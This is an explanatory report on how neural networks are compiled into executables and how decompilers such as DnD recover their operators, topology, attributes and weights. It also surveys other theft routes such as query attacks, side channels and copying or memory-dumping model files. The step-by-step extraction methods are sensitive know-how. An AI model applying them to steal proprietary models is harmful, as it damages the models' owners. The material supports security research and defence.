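# Extracting neural networks from compiled executables, and how keeping the binary secret in Intel SGX prevents it

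## How a neural network becomes an executable, and how executables are analysed

A neural network is a series of arithmetic steps that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label. Its owner can distribute it as a model file, which lists the steps and their numbers in a documented format. The owner can also compile it into an executable, a program that does the same arithmetic but contains only machine instructions and raw bytes, without the list. Compilation makes the network faster and smaller, but it does not reliably keep the network secret. In 2022 two research groups published decompilers, DnD and BTD, that recover the list from the program. To prevent this, the owner can scramble the program or keep it where an attacker cannot read it, such as the protected memory regions of Intel SGX. How well either defence works depends on what compilation removes from the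 network and what it leaves in the code.

### Operators, attributes, weights and topology

Each arithmetic step in a neural network is called an operator. A convolution slides a small grid of numbers over an image and computes a weighted sum at every position. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. ONNX, an open file format for moving networks between tools, defined 174 operators according to *DnD* (Wu, Kim and colleagues, 2022).

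Operators have attributes, which the network's designer sets. For a convolution, they include the size of the small grid called the filter or kernel, the stride (how many cells the filter moves at a time) and the padding (a border of zeros around the input). Many operators also have weights, the numbers that training adjusts, including the biases that an operator adds to its results. The topology describes which operator's output feeds which operator's input. It is not always a simple chain; in ResNet, a widely used image classifier, shortcuts carry one operator's output past the next few operators and add it back in later. Operator types, attributes and topology together make up the network's structure.

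A very small convolution shows how these fit together. The input is a 3 × 3 grid holding the numbers 1 to 9, and the filter is 2 × 2:

```
input        filter       output
1 2 3        1 2          37 47
4 5 6        3 4          67 77
7 8 9
```

With the filter over the top left corner, the sum is 1·1 + 2·2 + 4·3 + 5·4 = 37. One cell to the right it is 2·1 + 3·2 + 5·3 + 6·4 = 47, and the two lower positions give 67 and 77. The four numbers in the filter are the weights. The filter size of 2, the stride of 1 and the padding of 0 are the attributes, and they determine the size of the output. For an input In cells wide, a filter K cells wide, padding P on each side and stride S,

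Out = floor((In + 2P − K)/S) + 1

where floor means rounding down. Here that is floor((3 + 0 − 2)/1) + 1 = 2. A border of zeros one cell wide would make the output 4 × 4.

The input and output sizes do not always determine the filter size and stride. A 2 × 2 filter with stride 2 and a 3 × 3 filter with stride 1 both reduce this input to a single cell, so an analyst who knows only the sizes must examine the arithmetic itself to tell which was used.

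### From model file to machine code

A programmer could write the small convolution in C as four nested loops, two over the cells of the output and two over the cells of the filter:

```
for (r = 0; r < 2; r++)
  for (c = 0; c < 2; c++)
    for (a = 0; a < 2; a++)
      for (b = 0; b < 2; b++)
        out[r][c] += in[r+a][c+b] * w[a][b];
```

The last line runs sixteen times, but real layers are far larger. *te-comp* (Ngo, 2026), a paper on a compiler for microcontrollers, gives the code for a layer with 32 filters of 3 × 3 cells, three input channels and a 48 × 48 output, which requires about two million multiplications. At that scale, the network's speed depends largely on the order of the loops and how the numbers are arranged in memory. A deep learning compiler chooses both. The two compilers that matter most for decompilation research are TVM, which began at the University of Washington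 and is now an Apache project, and Glow, from Facebook.

The compiler first turns the model file into a graph, with operators as nodes and the data passing between them as edges. It needs the graph because ordinary compilers analyse loops over large arrays poorly. *Glow* (Rotem, Fix and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which one loop fills an array with 3s and the next fills the same array with 4s. Neither GCC nor LLVM, the standard open-source compilers, removed the redundant first loop. With a graph, the compiler can easily find and delete an operator whose output is unused.

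While processing the graph, the compiler computes in advance whatever does not depend on the input. Glow, for example, merges batch normalisation, a rescaling step common in image networks, into a neighbouring convolution. The weights in the finished program can therefore differ from those in the model file, even though the results agree. Glow also breaks large operators into smaller ones. It replaces a fully connected layer with a matrix product followed by an addition, so the layer no longer exists as a single operator.

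The compiler next performs operator fusion, which merges neighbouring operators into one function so that intermediate results need not be written to memory and read back. *TVM* (Chen, Moreau and colleagues, 2018) sets out rules for which operators may merge. Element-by-element operators, such as addition, can fuse with one another. A sum can fuse with the element-by-element operators that feed it, and a convolution can fuse with those that follow it. A sort cannot be fused. In the small example, a ReLU after the convolution would move inside the two outer loops and act on each output cell as soon as its sum was complete. Chen and colleagues measured speedups of 1.2 to 2 times from fusion on a graphics processor. The speedup from compiling depends heavily on the network. *Deep Learning Compilers* (Wen, Wang and Jiao, 2026) reports speedups of up to 8.21 times with PyTorch's compiler on graphs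 that suited fusion, and much smaller ones on others.

The next stage fits data and loops to the processor. Vector instructions apply one operation to several numbers at once, and they work best when those numbers are adjacent in memory. Suppose the small convolution had eight filters instead of one. The obvious layout stores the four weights of the first filter, then the four of the second, and so on. Glow can instead store the top left weights of all eight filters together, then the top right weights, and so on, so that a single load fetches eight numbers the processor needs together. Anyone who later copies the weights out of memory has to reverse this reordering.

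The compiler also restructures loops. Tiling splits them so that they work on blocks of data small enough for the processor's fast memory. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the three loops of a 1024 × 1024 matrix product become six, which step through the matrices in 8 × 8 blocks. Unrolling writes out the passes of a short loop one after another, so the innermost loop of the small convolution would become two separate multiply-and-add lines. TVM generates many variants of each operator and searches them using a learned model of their speed. Glow chooses among three strategies for convolutions, depending on the number of channels and the sizes of the input and filter buffers.

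In the last step, the deep learning compiler uses a conventional compiler, usually LLVM, to produce machine code. *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes how each operator, or each fused group of operators, typically becomes one function. By this stage, many attributes are constants. Glow replaces the arguments for array sizes and memory addresses with fixed numbers. Ngo's compiler produces C code with loops that stop at a literal 48 or 3, and the weights are in a read-only data section.

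Rotem and colleagues show the machine code for one fused addition and ReLU. The loop loads 32 numbers into four vector registers and adds 32 others to them. It then takes the larger of each sum and the value in a fifth register, using a maximum instruction that is the only trace of the ReLU, and stores the results.

### Interpreters, kernel libraries and standalone programs

All of this happens before the program reaches the device. With an interpreter, such as Google's TensorFlow Lite Micro, the device instead holds a model file and a general program that reads the file and calls a ready-made routine for each operator. An attacker who finds the file doesn't need to decompile anything because, as Wu and colleagues point out, it already contains the network's structure and weights. According to Ngo, interpreters also add 20 to 50 kilobytes of memory overhead, on chips that may have only 128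 kilobytes of working memory.

Microsoft's NNFusion and Google's XLA link the executable to a kernel library, a collection of hand-tuned operator routines. (A kernel here is one of these routines, not the filter of a convolution.) According to OpenXLA's *Using AOT compilation*, XLA's ahead-of-time tool drops the TensorFlow runtime and keeps only the kernels that the network uses. The resulting program has no model file, but it has a small wrapper function for each operator, which passes sizes and weight addresses to a library routine. Liu and colleagues consider these programs the easier target. The library code is the same from one network to the next, so an analyst can identify an operator by recognising its routine, and can read the operator's attributes from the routine's arguments as the program runs.

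The harder case is the standalone program that TVM and Glow can produce for ordinary processors, which contains the operators' code and the weights and has no library to recognise. This report calls such a program a "network executable". Some output from deep learning compilers does not fit this definition. The TVM module that Chen and colleagues described in 2018 consisted of the optimised graph, the compiled operators and the weights, so an attacker who obtained all three could have read the topology from the graph. When Liu and colleagues examined TVM, its output for graphics processors still included detailed model information in a runtime library.

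Compiled networks now run on very large and very small machines. *Mosaic* (2026), a paper on Meta's recommendation systems, describes models that are compiled ahead of time with AOTInductor and then serve live requests. Compiling and splitting the models together cut the use of graphics processors for serving by 56%. AOTInductor produces a shared library, which is often deployed on servers, according to PyTorch's *AOTInductor* (2025) documentation. Meta's case is evidence that companies compile their networks, but not that the decompilers of 2022 could recover them, because those tools do not handle code for graphics processors.

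Programs for small devices are more like the ones researchers have reverse-engineered. *A lightweight C Code Generator for Heterogeneous TinyML Systems* (Liu, Vogginger and Mayr, 2025) lists deployment toolkits from the chip makers STMicroelectronics, Analog Devices and NXP. Ambiq's *HeliosAOT* turns model files into standalone C for the company's low-power chips. With Ngo's compiler, a language model with 8.3 million parameters runs on a single-core microcontroller and generates about one token, or word fragment, per second.

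The repository of PyTorch's *Glow* has been read-only since 1 July 2025. Glow supported Arm's Cortex-M microcontrollers, although Ngo writes that it does not. Wu and colleagues' extraction of a network from an NXP board with a Cortex-M7 processor shows that it did, and NXP's *eIQ Glow Ahead of Time User Guide* (2020) explains how to link Glow's output into applications built with the company's microcontroller software kit.

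### Reading a program without its source

An analyst who has only the executable begins with disassembly, which translates the bytes back into processor instructions. In some software, overlapping instructions or data mixed in with the code interfere with this step. Liu and colleagues found neither problem, even in heavily optimised network executables.

The analyst's tools then build a control-flow graph by grouping the instructions into blocks that run from beginning to end without a jump, and drawing an arrow wherever one block can lead to another. Loops appear in the graph as cycles, so the small convolution, before any optimisation, appears as four nested cycles. Developers often strip a program before release, which removes the names of its functions and variables, but the control-flow graph can still be recovered because the processor needs the jumps.

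Static analysis examines the code without running it on real inputs. It can in principle cover everything the program might do, but it has to work out values that could be read directly from a running program. Dynamic analysis runs the program and records its instructions or memory accesses. The recorded values are exact, but they cover only the part of the program that the run reached.

Symbolic execution replaces numbers with symbols and keeps track of the formula that builds up. Take two lines of a program:

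```
t = x1 * w1
y = t + x2 * w2
```

These lines give y = 5 for the first two products of the small convolution, 1·1 and 2·2, but many other calculations also give 5. When executed on symbols, the same lines give y = x1·w1 + x2·w2, which is recognisable as the start of a weighted sum.

Branches are a problem for symbolic execution. When the program tests a symbol, the result could be true or false, so the engine has to follow both paths. Ten such tests in a row can produce 1,024 paths, and twenty can produce more than a million, which is called path explosion. Loops are a common cause because they test their exit condition on every pass, and a neural network operator is mostly loops.

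In taint analysis, the analyst marks a value and follows the marks through the program, either forwards to everything that depends on the value or backwards to everything that contributed to it. In a recording of the small convolution, an analyst who works backwards from the output 37 reaches four input cells, four weights, and the multiplications and additions that combined them. This excludes the instructions that computed the other three outputs and those that only control the loops, so symbolic execution has a much shorter list of instructions to process.

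### Why a C decompiler does not return the network

Decompilers for ordinary software have existed for decades. Tools such as the commercial Hex-Rays and the free Ghidra, from the US National Security Agency, turn machine code into something like C. They also work on neural network executables, but the C they produce describes loops and additions. The analyst still has to work out that a function is, for example, a convolution with a 3 × 3 filter and a stride of 1.

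Wu and colleagues show how wide that gap can be by compiling one convolution twice and running Hex-Rays on both results. TVM's code for an Arm chip decompiled to fairly readable loops around one multiplication and one addition. Glow's code for an x86 processor, the kind found in most PCs and servers, decompiled to five nested loops containing a statement with eight vector multiplications nested within seven vector additions. Instructions that shuffle numbers within registers surrounded that statement, and the paper omits more than 200 lines from the printed excerpt. The output is this long because Hex-Rays does not recognise vectorised arithmetic as a single mathematical operation and writes out each part separately. A convolution with a different filter size and padding, also compiled with Glow for x86, had a different structure again.

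Liu and colleagues found the same variety when they drew control-flow graphs for the first convolution of VGG16, another image classifier. Glow's graph was dense and tangled. Fusion made TVM's graph simpler with full optimisation than with none, and NNFusion's was just a short path to a library routine. A catalogue of what convolutions look like in machine code would need an entry for every combination of compiler, processor, optimisation level and attributes, and a new compiler version could put it out of date.

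Rotem and colleagues remarked in 2018 that it is hard to turn a sequence of seven loops back into a convolution. They were explaining why an ordinary C++ compiler could not be relied on to optimise neural networks, but a decompiler faces the same problem. DnD and BTD both solve it by relying on the mathematics, which stays the same however the code is arranged. For example, every version of the small convolution has to compute 1·1 + 2·2 + 4·3 + 5·4 for its first cell.

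### What makes network executables easier than other software

A compiled network is a much more regular program than a web browser or a word processor. The boundaries between its parts mostly survive compilation, since each operator or fused group of operators has its own function, which takes its inputs and outputs as arguments. Fusion can put a convolution and a ReLU in the same function, which the analyst then has to separate, but the operator fused with a convolution is usually a simple one like ReLU.

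The functions contain nested loops full of arithmetic, which makes them easy to pick out from the rest of the program. The loops are also unusually simple. Each counter starts at a constant, increases by a constant and stops at a constant, because every size is known at compile time. Those constants reveal information about the attributes. For example, in the unoptimised version of the small convolution, the two inner loops each run twice because the filter is two cells wide.

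The path through a network executable hardly depends on the input, and this property helps an analyst most. The compiled code can compute a ReLU by taking a maximum, without branching, and the checks for padding depend on the position of the filter, not on the contents of the image. A recorded run of ordinary software can miss some of the code, but in a network executable any input of the right format passes through every operator. Liu and colleagues note that even a meaningless image will do. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025), a more recent decompiler, relies on the same fact.

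Operators that sort or search, such as the one that discards overlapping boxes in object detection, are exceptions. They branch on their data, and DnD could not handle them. A network that sends each input through only some of its weights would be a more serious exception, because a single run would leave part of the network unrecorded.

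## What counts as extracting a model from a binary

An analyst can recover a list of a neural network's operators from its executable, a complete working copy of the network, or something in between. To judge a decompiler, we need to know which of these it produced and how its makers checked the result.

### The four levels of recovery

A complete recovery has four levels: the type of each operator, the topology, the attributes and the weights. Suppose a network is the small 2 × 2 convolution followed by a ReLU. With the first three levels, the analyst could build an untrained network of the same shape, but it would lack the weights 1, 2, 3 and 4, the only part that came from training.

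Not every operator involves all four levels. Liu and colleagues sort operators by what remains to be found once their type and place are known. Nothing remains for a ReLU or an addition. Pooling, which reduces each small block of cells to its maximum or average, has only attributes, and a bias addition has only weights. Convolutions and fully connected layers have both, and they make up most of a typical network.

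The ResNet18 that Liu and colleagues tested has 69 operators and 11.7 million weights, and their VGG16 has 41 operators and 138 million weights. The structure of either would fit on a few pages. Researchers published both designs years ago, so a company that trains VGG16 on its own data has only the weights to protect.

Settings that matter only during training, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), leave no trace in the executable. Wu and colleagues do not try to recover them with DnD.

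### Identical structure, identical outputs and similar behaviour

The strictest standard of success requires the rebuilt network to have the same operators as the owner's model, connected in the same way. Wu and colleagues tested 15 executables, compiled from three networks with two compilers for three processor families, and the rebuilt network met this standard in all 15 cases.

In a separate test of outputs, they gave 10,000 inputs to each original network and its rebuilt version, and the predicted labels agreed every time. Liu and colleagues used only 100 images for each image classifier, but they compared confidence scores as well as labels and allowed only rounding differences. Matching scores is a stricter test, because two networks can both label a picture "cat" when one is 90% confident and the other 60%. Liu and colleagues first recompiled the rebuilt network with the original compiler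 and settings, since a different compiler can produce slightly different numbers from the same network.

A rebuilt network can pass the output test and fail the structure test if the compiler has merged operators, as Glow does with batch normalisation. Suppose the owner's model follows the small convolution with a normalisation step that halves each result and adds 1. The compiler can merge the two steps by halving the filter's weights and giving the convolution a bias of 1. For the top left cell, the calculations are:

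```
separate:  0.5 × (1·1 + 2·2 + 4·3 + 5·4) + 1      = 19.5
merged:    1·0.5 + 2·1 + 4·1.5 + 5·2 + 1          = 19.5
```

The executable contains only the merged filter (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2) and the bias. A filter of 2, 4, 6 and 8 with a normalisation step that multiplies by 0.25 and adds 1 would compile to the same numbers, so no decompiler could determine which of the two the owner had trained. The recovered network has one operator instead of the original two, but it gives the same output for every input.

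Other changes are reversible. When a compiler fuses a convolution with a ReLU, both formulas remain in the code, and DnD separated them in its 15 tests. In Wu and colleagues' drawing, the ResNet used in those tests had no normalisation operators to merge. Liu and colleagues compared topologies only for executables that TVM had compiled without optimisation, and those topologies matched the originals. For optimised executables, they relied on the outputs.

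The loosest standard is similar behaviour, which means the copy usually gives the same kind of answer as the original. Li and colleagues' NeuroDeX meets only this standard for quantised networks, whose weights the compiler stores as low-precision integers to save memory. The networks it rebuilt from eight such executables had an average top-1 accuracy of 72%, meaning their first choice of label was correct 72% of the time. NeuroDeX uses a learning procedure to convert the integers back to decimals, so the attacker needs a small amount of training data as well as the executable.

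Here, extracting a model from a binary means recovering enough of its structure and weights from the executable to rebuild a network that gives the same outputs. Identical outputs are the most useful standard for judging a theft, because a copy that meets it works as well as the original and an attacker who can run the program can check the match. Checking the structure would require the original model file, which an attacker who has to decompile the program doesn't have.

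### What the attacker must have

DnD, BTD and NeuroDeX all start from a complete copy of the executable. The executable can be stripped of its symbols, and the attacker needs no prior knowledge of the network's design or weights. But the code must be readable. Wu and colleagues exclude programs that are obfuscated, encrypted or packed (compressed, with a routine that unpacks them when the program starts).

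DnD needs nothing else because it never runs the program. BTD and NeuroDeX must also run the program and record its memory accesses, which requires only one input in a valid format. BTD's rules depend on the compiler, so it must know which compiler produced the program and whether optimisation was on. It infers both from the machine code. Liu and colleagues found no errors in these inferences when they tested them on the image networks in ONNX Zoo, a public collection of models.

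Having to run the program is a small obstacle for an attacker who owns the device. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng et al., 2026), a survey of attacks on AI systems in phones, treats observing a network on one's own instrumented phone as practical. Being able to observe it on another user's phone is a much stronger assumption.

Getting the file is often easy too. Anyone can download an Android app and unpack it with a free tool. Operating systems are nearly as easy to get. For *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), Agyemang, Asante and colleagues downloaded Apple's public firmware images and searched them for models. They found more models on an old iPhone and on a virtual one that they had jailbroken to remove Apple's restrictions on what the user can access. A microcontroller may have no file system to search, but it may have a debug port. Wu and colleagues used one to copy the program from their NXP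 board.

When the program runs on a server, its owner never hands it out, so an attacker has to break in or already have administrator rights, as some of a cloud provider's staff do. Li and colleagues limit their threat model to devices outside the data centre, but a decompiler works the same way on a file copied from a server.

### Three other ways to steal a network

Decompilation is one of several ways to steal a network, and they differ in what the attacker needs and gets.

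| Method | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Decompiling the executable | A readable copy of the program and, for some tools, the ability to record it running | The structure and weights of a working copy |
| Querying the network | Answers to many suitable inputs, and hardware for training | Usually a new network that behaves similarly |
| Measuring side channels | Access to signals such as power use or cache activity during inference | Usually the structure, sometimes weights |
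| Copying a model file | The app package or, if the file is encrypted, the memory of the running app | The owner's model, complete |

In a query attack, the attacker sends the network a large set of inputs, such as images from a public collection, and records the outputs. The attacker then trains a new network on these pairs. Liu and colleagues list several difficulties. The attacker has to know what the network is for to choose inputs, and suitable ones may be scarce if the owner trained it on private data such as medical images. Training takes a lot of computation, and existing methods generally require the attacker to know the network's structure.

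Queries can also reveal some exact weights. *Security Analysis of ChatGPT* (2025) describes an attack that recovered one layer and some other parameter information from large commercial language models, including PaLM-2, for less than $20 in queries. This is a small part of each model. Keeping the binary secret does not prevent either kind of query attack, because the attacker uses only the model's answers.

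Side channels require closer access to the machine. In one attack that Huang and colleagues describe, the attacker records the power use of a phone running known networks, trains a classifier to recognise their structures, and then applies it to a recording of the victim's network. Another attack, DeepCache, targets compiled executables. It tracks which parts of the processor's cache the program uses and infers operator types and attributes from the pattern.

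According to Liu and colleagues, attacks of this kind mostly recover a model's structure. But *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of model theft from devices, lists several that also target weights, and one, Hermes, that targets the whole model by intercepting traffic between a computer's processor and its graphics card.

The simplest method is to copy the model file, and many app developers have done little to prevent it. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) stored their models unencrypted. On Google Play, 26% of the machine-learning apps encrypted their models, compared with 66% in the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant. An earlier study, which Nayan and colleagues summarise, extracted 211 models from 16,500 Google Play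 apps and found that 19.2% of them were encrypted.

Apple's own software shows that the problem extends beyond small developers and beyond 2020. Agyemang and colleagues found readable weights in 368 of the 1,137 model files and bundles they collected. The figure may be somewhat high because their test accepted any data that could plausibly be decimal numbers, and in 43 of the 281 weight files that passed, every sampled value was the same. *TZ-LLM* (2025) describes the same danger for language models on phones, where a user who jailbreaks the device may be able to extract the weights.

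### Borderline cases

An app may contain an interpreter and an encrypted model file. Decompiling the interpreter does not reveal the model, because the same code runs any model. But the app must decrypt the file before using it, so Sun and colleagues attached a monitoring tool to the running app. The tool searched large blocks of memory, just before the app released them, for words such as "conv1" and "relu" that usually appear in model files. If the format was unknown, it looked for a block the same size as the encrypted file.

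This worked on 66% of the apps they analysed this way. The 18 distinct models they captured appeared in 347 apps, because many developers license the same model from the same supplier. Some of the captured models had been encrypted several times, or their code had been encrypted as well. In a pilot study for *THEMIS* (2025), however, the method failed on nearly half of the encrypted models, partly because developers can write their own decryption functions. When it succeeds, the attacker gets the original model file, so this is file theft and not extraction from a binary.

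Apple's compiled models are harder to classify. An app developer's tools turn a model into a bundle that Apple calls compiled, and no public decompiler exists for these bundles. Agyemang and colleagues nevertheless converted 155 of the 855 bundles they examined into a format that Apple's desktop tools can load. Those bundles still contained the weights and a text description of the network in Apple's intermediate language, so the researchers only had to convert between file formats, without interpreting machine code.

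Recovering a network from an executable linked to a known kernel library counts as extraction from a binary, because the analyst still has to assemble the network from calls to library routines. Liu and colleagues did this automatically for a VGG11 network compiled with NNFusion. They could not compare the result with the original, which was in NNFusion's own bytecode, and NNFusion crashed when they tried to recompile it, so they rebuilt the network in PyTorch. On every test input, the rebuilt network's outputs were within 0.0001 of the executable's.

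Partial recoveries are the hardest to classify. DnD skips any operator it does not support and reports where the function is, leaving the analyst to fill the gap. BTD can make errors without detecting them. In one optimised ResNet18 executable, TVM had stored a convolution's weights in an unusual order, and BTD failed to recover about 73,000 of them, or 0.6% of the network's total, without detecting the error. The rebuilt network's outputs differed from the original's until Liu and colleagues used the original model to correct that operator by hand.

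That extraction failed by the output standard. An attacker would not have had the original model to correct the copy, but could have found the faulty operator by running the executable beside the copy and comparing the results after each operator. Liu and colleagues add that even a partly recovered network can help with a query attack. It gives the attacker most of the weights and the structure, which query methods usually assume is known, so the attacker has much less left to train.

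## Recovering a network by static symbolic execution

DnD recovers a neural network from its executable without running the program. Wu and colleagues presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2022 as the first neural network decompiler that does not depend on a particular compiler or processor. An operator such as convolution does the same arithmetic at every position, so a formula for one pass through its loops, with the loop counters left as symbols, describes every pass. DnD extracts this formula from the machine code and uses it first to identify the operator and then to find the weights.

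Wu and colleagues explain the method with a convolution the same size as the small example, a 2 × 2 filter on a 3 × 3 input. They call its four loop counters i and j (rows and columns of the output) and u and v (rows and columns of the filter), and they call the arrays input, filter and output. The machine code contains none of these names, only registers, memory addresses and jumps. Suppose the network continues with a ReLU and then a fully connected layer, which turns the four output values into two scores.

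### Finding the operator functions

DnD uses angr, an open-source toolkit, to disassemble the program and build its control-flow graph. It then looks for functions that could be operators. A function qualifies if it contains nested loops or calls a mathematical routine from the standard library, such as the exponential that softmax uses to turn scores into probabilities. In the small network, the convolution has four nested loops and the other two operators have two each, so all three qualify.

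Code other than the network's operators can also qualify. For example, a camera program might have a routine that uses nested loops to resize photographs. To exclude such routines, DnD checks which functions call the candidates. A network executable has an inference function that calls the operators in order, so DnD picks the function that calls the most candidates and discards any candidate that this function does not call. DnD therefore discards the resizing routine if only the camera code calls it.

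### Finding the loop counters

To work out which registers hold the loop counters i, j, u and v, DnD next executes each operator function on symbols, from entry to exit. Whenever the opening block of a loop puts a constant into a general-purpose register, DnD replaces the constant with a symbol and treats the register as a possible counter. It accepts the register only if the test that ends the loop depends on it and the loop body increases it by a constant. For example, DnD rejects a register that holds a fixed array size because its value never changes.

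At each loop test, the engine could repeat the loop or exit. Following both paths through four nested loops would lead to path explosion, so DnD follows only the exit path and records the exit condition.

For i, DnD now has a starting value of 0, a step of 1 and the condition i < 2. It passes these to a constraint solver, a program that finds values meeting a set of conditions, and gets an iteration count of 2. The other three counters of the small convolution have the same start, step and iteration count.

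### One pass through each loop

DnD then executes the function a second time, with the four counters as symbols, and goes through each loop only once. To leave the innermost loop, for example, it sets v to 2, the value that ends the loop.

Memory is a difficulty here. When the code reads input[i+u][j+v], the address depends on four symbols, and a symbolic execution engine would normally choose one concrete address and continue with that. DnD instead returns the address formula itself, with a note that the value came from memory. When the code multiplies two such values and writes the result, DnD records both the address written and the expression:

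```
output[i][j] += input[i+u][j+v] * filter[u][v]
```

This one line represents all sixteen passes. When i and j are both 1, and u and v each take the values 0 and 1, it gives 5·1 + 6·2 + 8·3 + 9·4 = 77, the bottom right cell of the output. A layer with two million multiplications also needs only one pass through each loop, because larger loop counts do not change the formula.

The shortcut works because the passes of a typical operator do not depend on one another. Each pass of a convolution does add to a running total, but DnD recognises the repeated addition as a sum. In a sort, what each pass does depends on comparisons in earlier passes, so one pass is not enough to infer the others.

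Some branches check for something other than the end of a loop, such as padding. If the small convolution's input had a one-cell border of zeros, its rows would be numbered 0 to 4, and the code would check whether i+u was 0 or 4 before reading a real cell. DnD follows both sides of such a branch and keeps the condition, which it needs later to work out the padding.

### From an expression to a formula

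DnD translates the recorded line, which still looks like program code, into a notation with two kinds of function. Reducing functions (sum, average, maximum and minimum) turn many values into one. Transforming functions, such as multiplication, square root and the exponential, take one or two values.

To translate the line, DnD has to know which counters the sum runs over. The expression contains i, j, u and v, but the output address contains only i and j. The sum must therefore run over u and v, and the result is:

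```
address:   output[i][j]
formula:   Sum(Mul(input[i+u][j+v], filter[u][v])) over u, v
counters:  i, j, u, v, each with start 0, step 1, count 2
```

A max-pooling operator with blocks of the same size would have Max in place of Sum and no multiplication by a filter.

### Undoing unrolling and fusion

Compilers rarely leave the loops in this form. Suppose the compiler unrolls the innermost loop of the small convolution and fuses the ReLU into it. The code becomes:

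```
for (i = 0; i < 2; i++)
  for (j = 0; j < 2; j++) {
    for (u = 0; u < 2; u++) {
      output[i][j] += input[i+u][j]   * filter[u][0];
      output[i][j] += input[i+u][j+1] * filter[u][1];
    }
    output[i][j] = ReLU(output[i][j]);
  }
```

The counter v has disappeared, and DnD records three expressions instead of one. The first two differ only in their column indices, which change from 0 to 1 for the filter and from j to j+1 for the input. DnD detects this regular change and introduces a new counter that starts at 0, rises by 1 and has a count of 2. This step, called loop rerolling, restores the original sum over u and v.

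The third expression belongs to a different operator. When a compiler fuses two operators, the second is usually an activation function, a simple operator like ReLU that acts on each number separately. DnD therefore looks for an activation among the expressions, splits it off and writes one formula for the convolution and another for the ReLU. This rule of thumb handles the common case, but a compiler can also fuse a convolution with other operators.

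### Matching formulas to operators

A formula can be drawn as a tree. The tree for the convolution has Sum at the top, Mul below it, and the input and filter as the two branches below Mul. DnD identifies the operator by comparing this tree with a collection of templates.

Wu and colleagues made the templates by writing a small instance of each operator in ONNX, compiling it with Glow and running DnD's analysis on the result, so they did not have to write a recognition rule for every operator. The TVM executables were a useful test of this approach because DnD had to match formulas from TVM's code to templates from Glow's.

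Two trees match if they have the same shape and the same function at every node. DnD tries the branches in every order, so a + b matches b + a. It also uses angr's simplifier to recognise that shifting a binary number one place to the left doubles it.

A fully connected layer has the same tree as a convolution, since it also adds up products of inputs and weights. For the layer with four inputs and two scores, the code is:

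```
for (i = 0; i < 4; i++)
  for (j = 0; j < 2; j++)
    score[j] += x[i] * weight[j][i];
```

DnD tells fully connected layers from convolutions by counting loops. A fully connected layer has two, and a convolution has at least four. The test also works for the 1 × 1 convolutions in ResNet. The loops over the filter's height and width would run only once, so a compiler may remove them, but the four loops over output rows, output columns, input channels and filters remain.

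### Connecting the operators

The inference function gives the order in which the operators run. To find which operators exchange data, DnD substitutes the smallest and largest counter values into each address formula to get the range of memory that the operator reads or writes.

Suppose each number takes four bytes and the convolution's output starts at address 2000. The cells from output[0][0] to output[1][1] then fill addresses 2000 to 2015. If the ReLU reads the same range, DnD connects the convolution to the ReLU. An addition at the end of a ResNet shortcut reads two ranges written by two operators, so it gets two connections.

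The same comparison separates weights from data. Suppose the convolution also reads addresses 1000 to 1015, and no earlier operator writes to them. DnD then identifies this range as holding the filter.

### Reading out attributes and weights

The filter's address contains two counters, u and v, each with a count of 2, so DnD concludes that there is one 2 × 2 filter. With eight filters, the address would contain a third counter with a count of 8. The counters in the output address, i and j, give an output of 2 × 2. DnD recorded no padding checks, so the padding is 0.

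To read the weights, DnD substitutes every combination of u and v into the filter's address formula. If the compiler stores the filter row by row, the formula is 1000 + 8u + 4v, which gives addresses 1000, 1004, 1008 and 1012, where DnD finds 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the compiler stores the filter column by column, memory holds 1, 3, 2, 4, but the formula becomes 1000 + 4u + 8v, so DnD still reads the weights in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. DnD writes the operators, connections, attributes and weights to an ONNX file.

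That leaves the stride, for which Wu and colleagues give this formula, where F is the width of the filter:

S = (In − F + 2P + 1)/Out

For the small convolution it gives (3 − 2 + 0 + 1)/2 = 1, which is correct. But it ignores the rounding in the formula for the output size, Out = floor((In − F + 2P)/S) + 1. Let R be the remainder after dividing In − F + 2P by the true stride S. Then In − F + 2P = S(Out − 1) + R, and the formula actually gives

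(S(Out − 1) + R + 1)/Out = S − (S − 1 − R)/Out

This equals S only if R = S − 1. With a stride of 1 the remainder is always 0, so the formula is always exact. With larger strides it depends on the sizes:

| Layer | In | F | P | True stride | Out | Result of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The small convolution | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2/2 = 1 |
| 3 × 3 filter, even-sized image | 224 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 112 | 224/112 = 2 |
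| 3 × 3 filter, odd-sized image | 33 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 17 | 33/17 ≈ 1.94 |
| 16 × 16 filter, separate patches | 224 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 14 | 209/14 ≈ 14.93 |

Rounding up corrects the third result but not the fourth, which would become 15. The fourth layer is the usual first step of a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts an image into patches. Even the correct size formula does not determine this layer's stride, because strides of 15 and 16 both produce an output 14 cells wide.

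DnD already has better evidence of the stride. If the small convolution had a stride of 2, its code would read input[2i+u][2j+v], so the stride would appear as the number multiplying i. Wu and colleagues do not describe using this evidence.

The error did not affect their test results. One convolution in their ResNet has a 32-cell input, a 3 × 3 filter, a stride of 2 and a border on only two of its four sides. Counting that border once gives 31/16. The rebuilt network still labelled every image as the original did, so the program must round the result or count the padding differently. A later paper from the group, Wu, Zou and colleagues' *NeuroScope* (2025), uses the same formula, rearranged to give the output size. Li and colleagues use the version with rounding in NeuroDeX.

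### Tests on 37 networks and 15 executables

To find out how many networks DnD could handle, Wu and colleagues collected 37 from ONNX Zoo and MLPerf Tiny, a set of benchmarks for small devices. The networks included image classifiers, the object detector YOLO and the language model GPT-2, and together used 70 kinds of operator. Wu and colleagues report that DnD could produce templates for 59 of them (84%), which covered every operator in 30 of the networks (81%). However, they list 13 operators as unsupported, which would leave 57, not 59.

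These figures measure how many networks DnD might be able to decompile. Wu and colleagues actually decompiled three:

| Network | Operators | Connections | Weights | Source of test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST classifier | 12 | 12 | 6,000 | MNIST, handwritten digits |
| ResNet v1 | 25 | 27 | 80,000 | CIFAR-10, small photographs |
| MobileNets v2 | 105 | 115 | 3.4 million | ImageNet, larger photographs |

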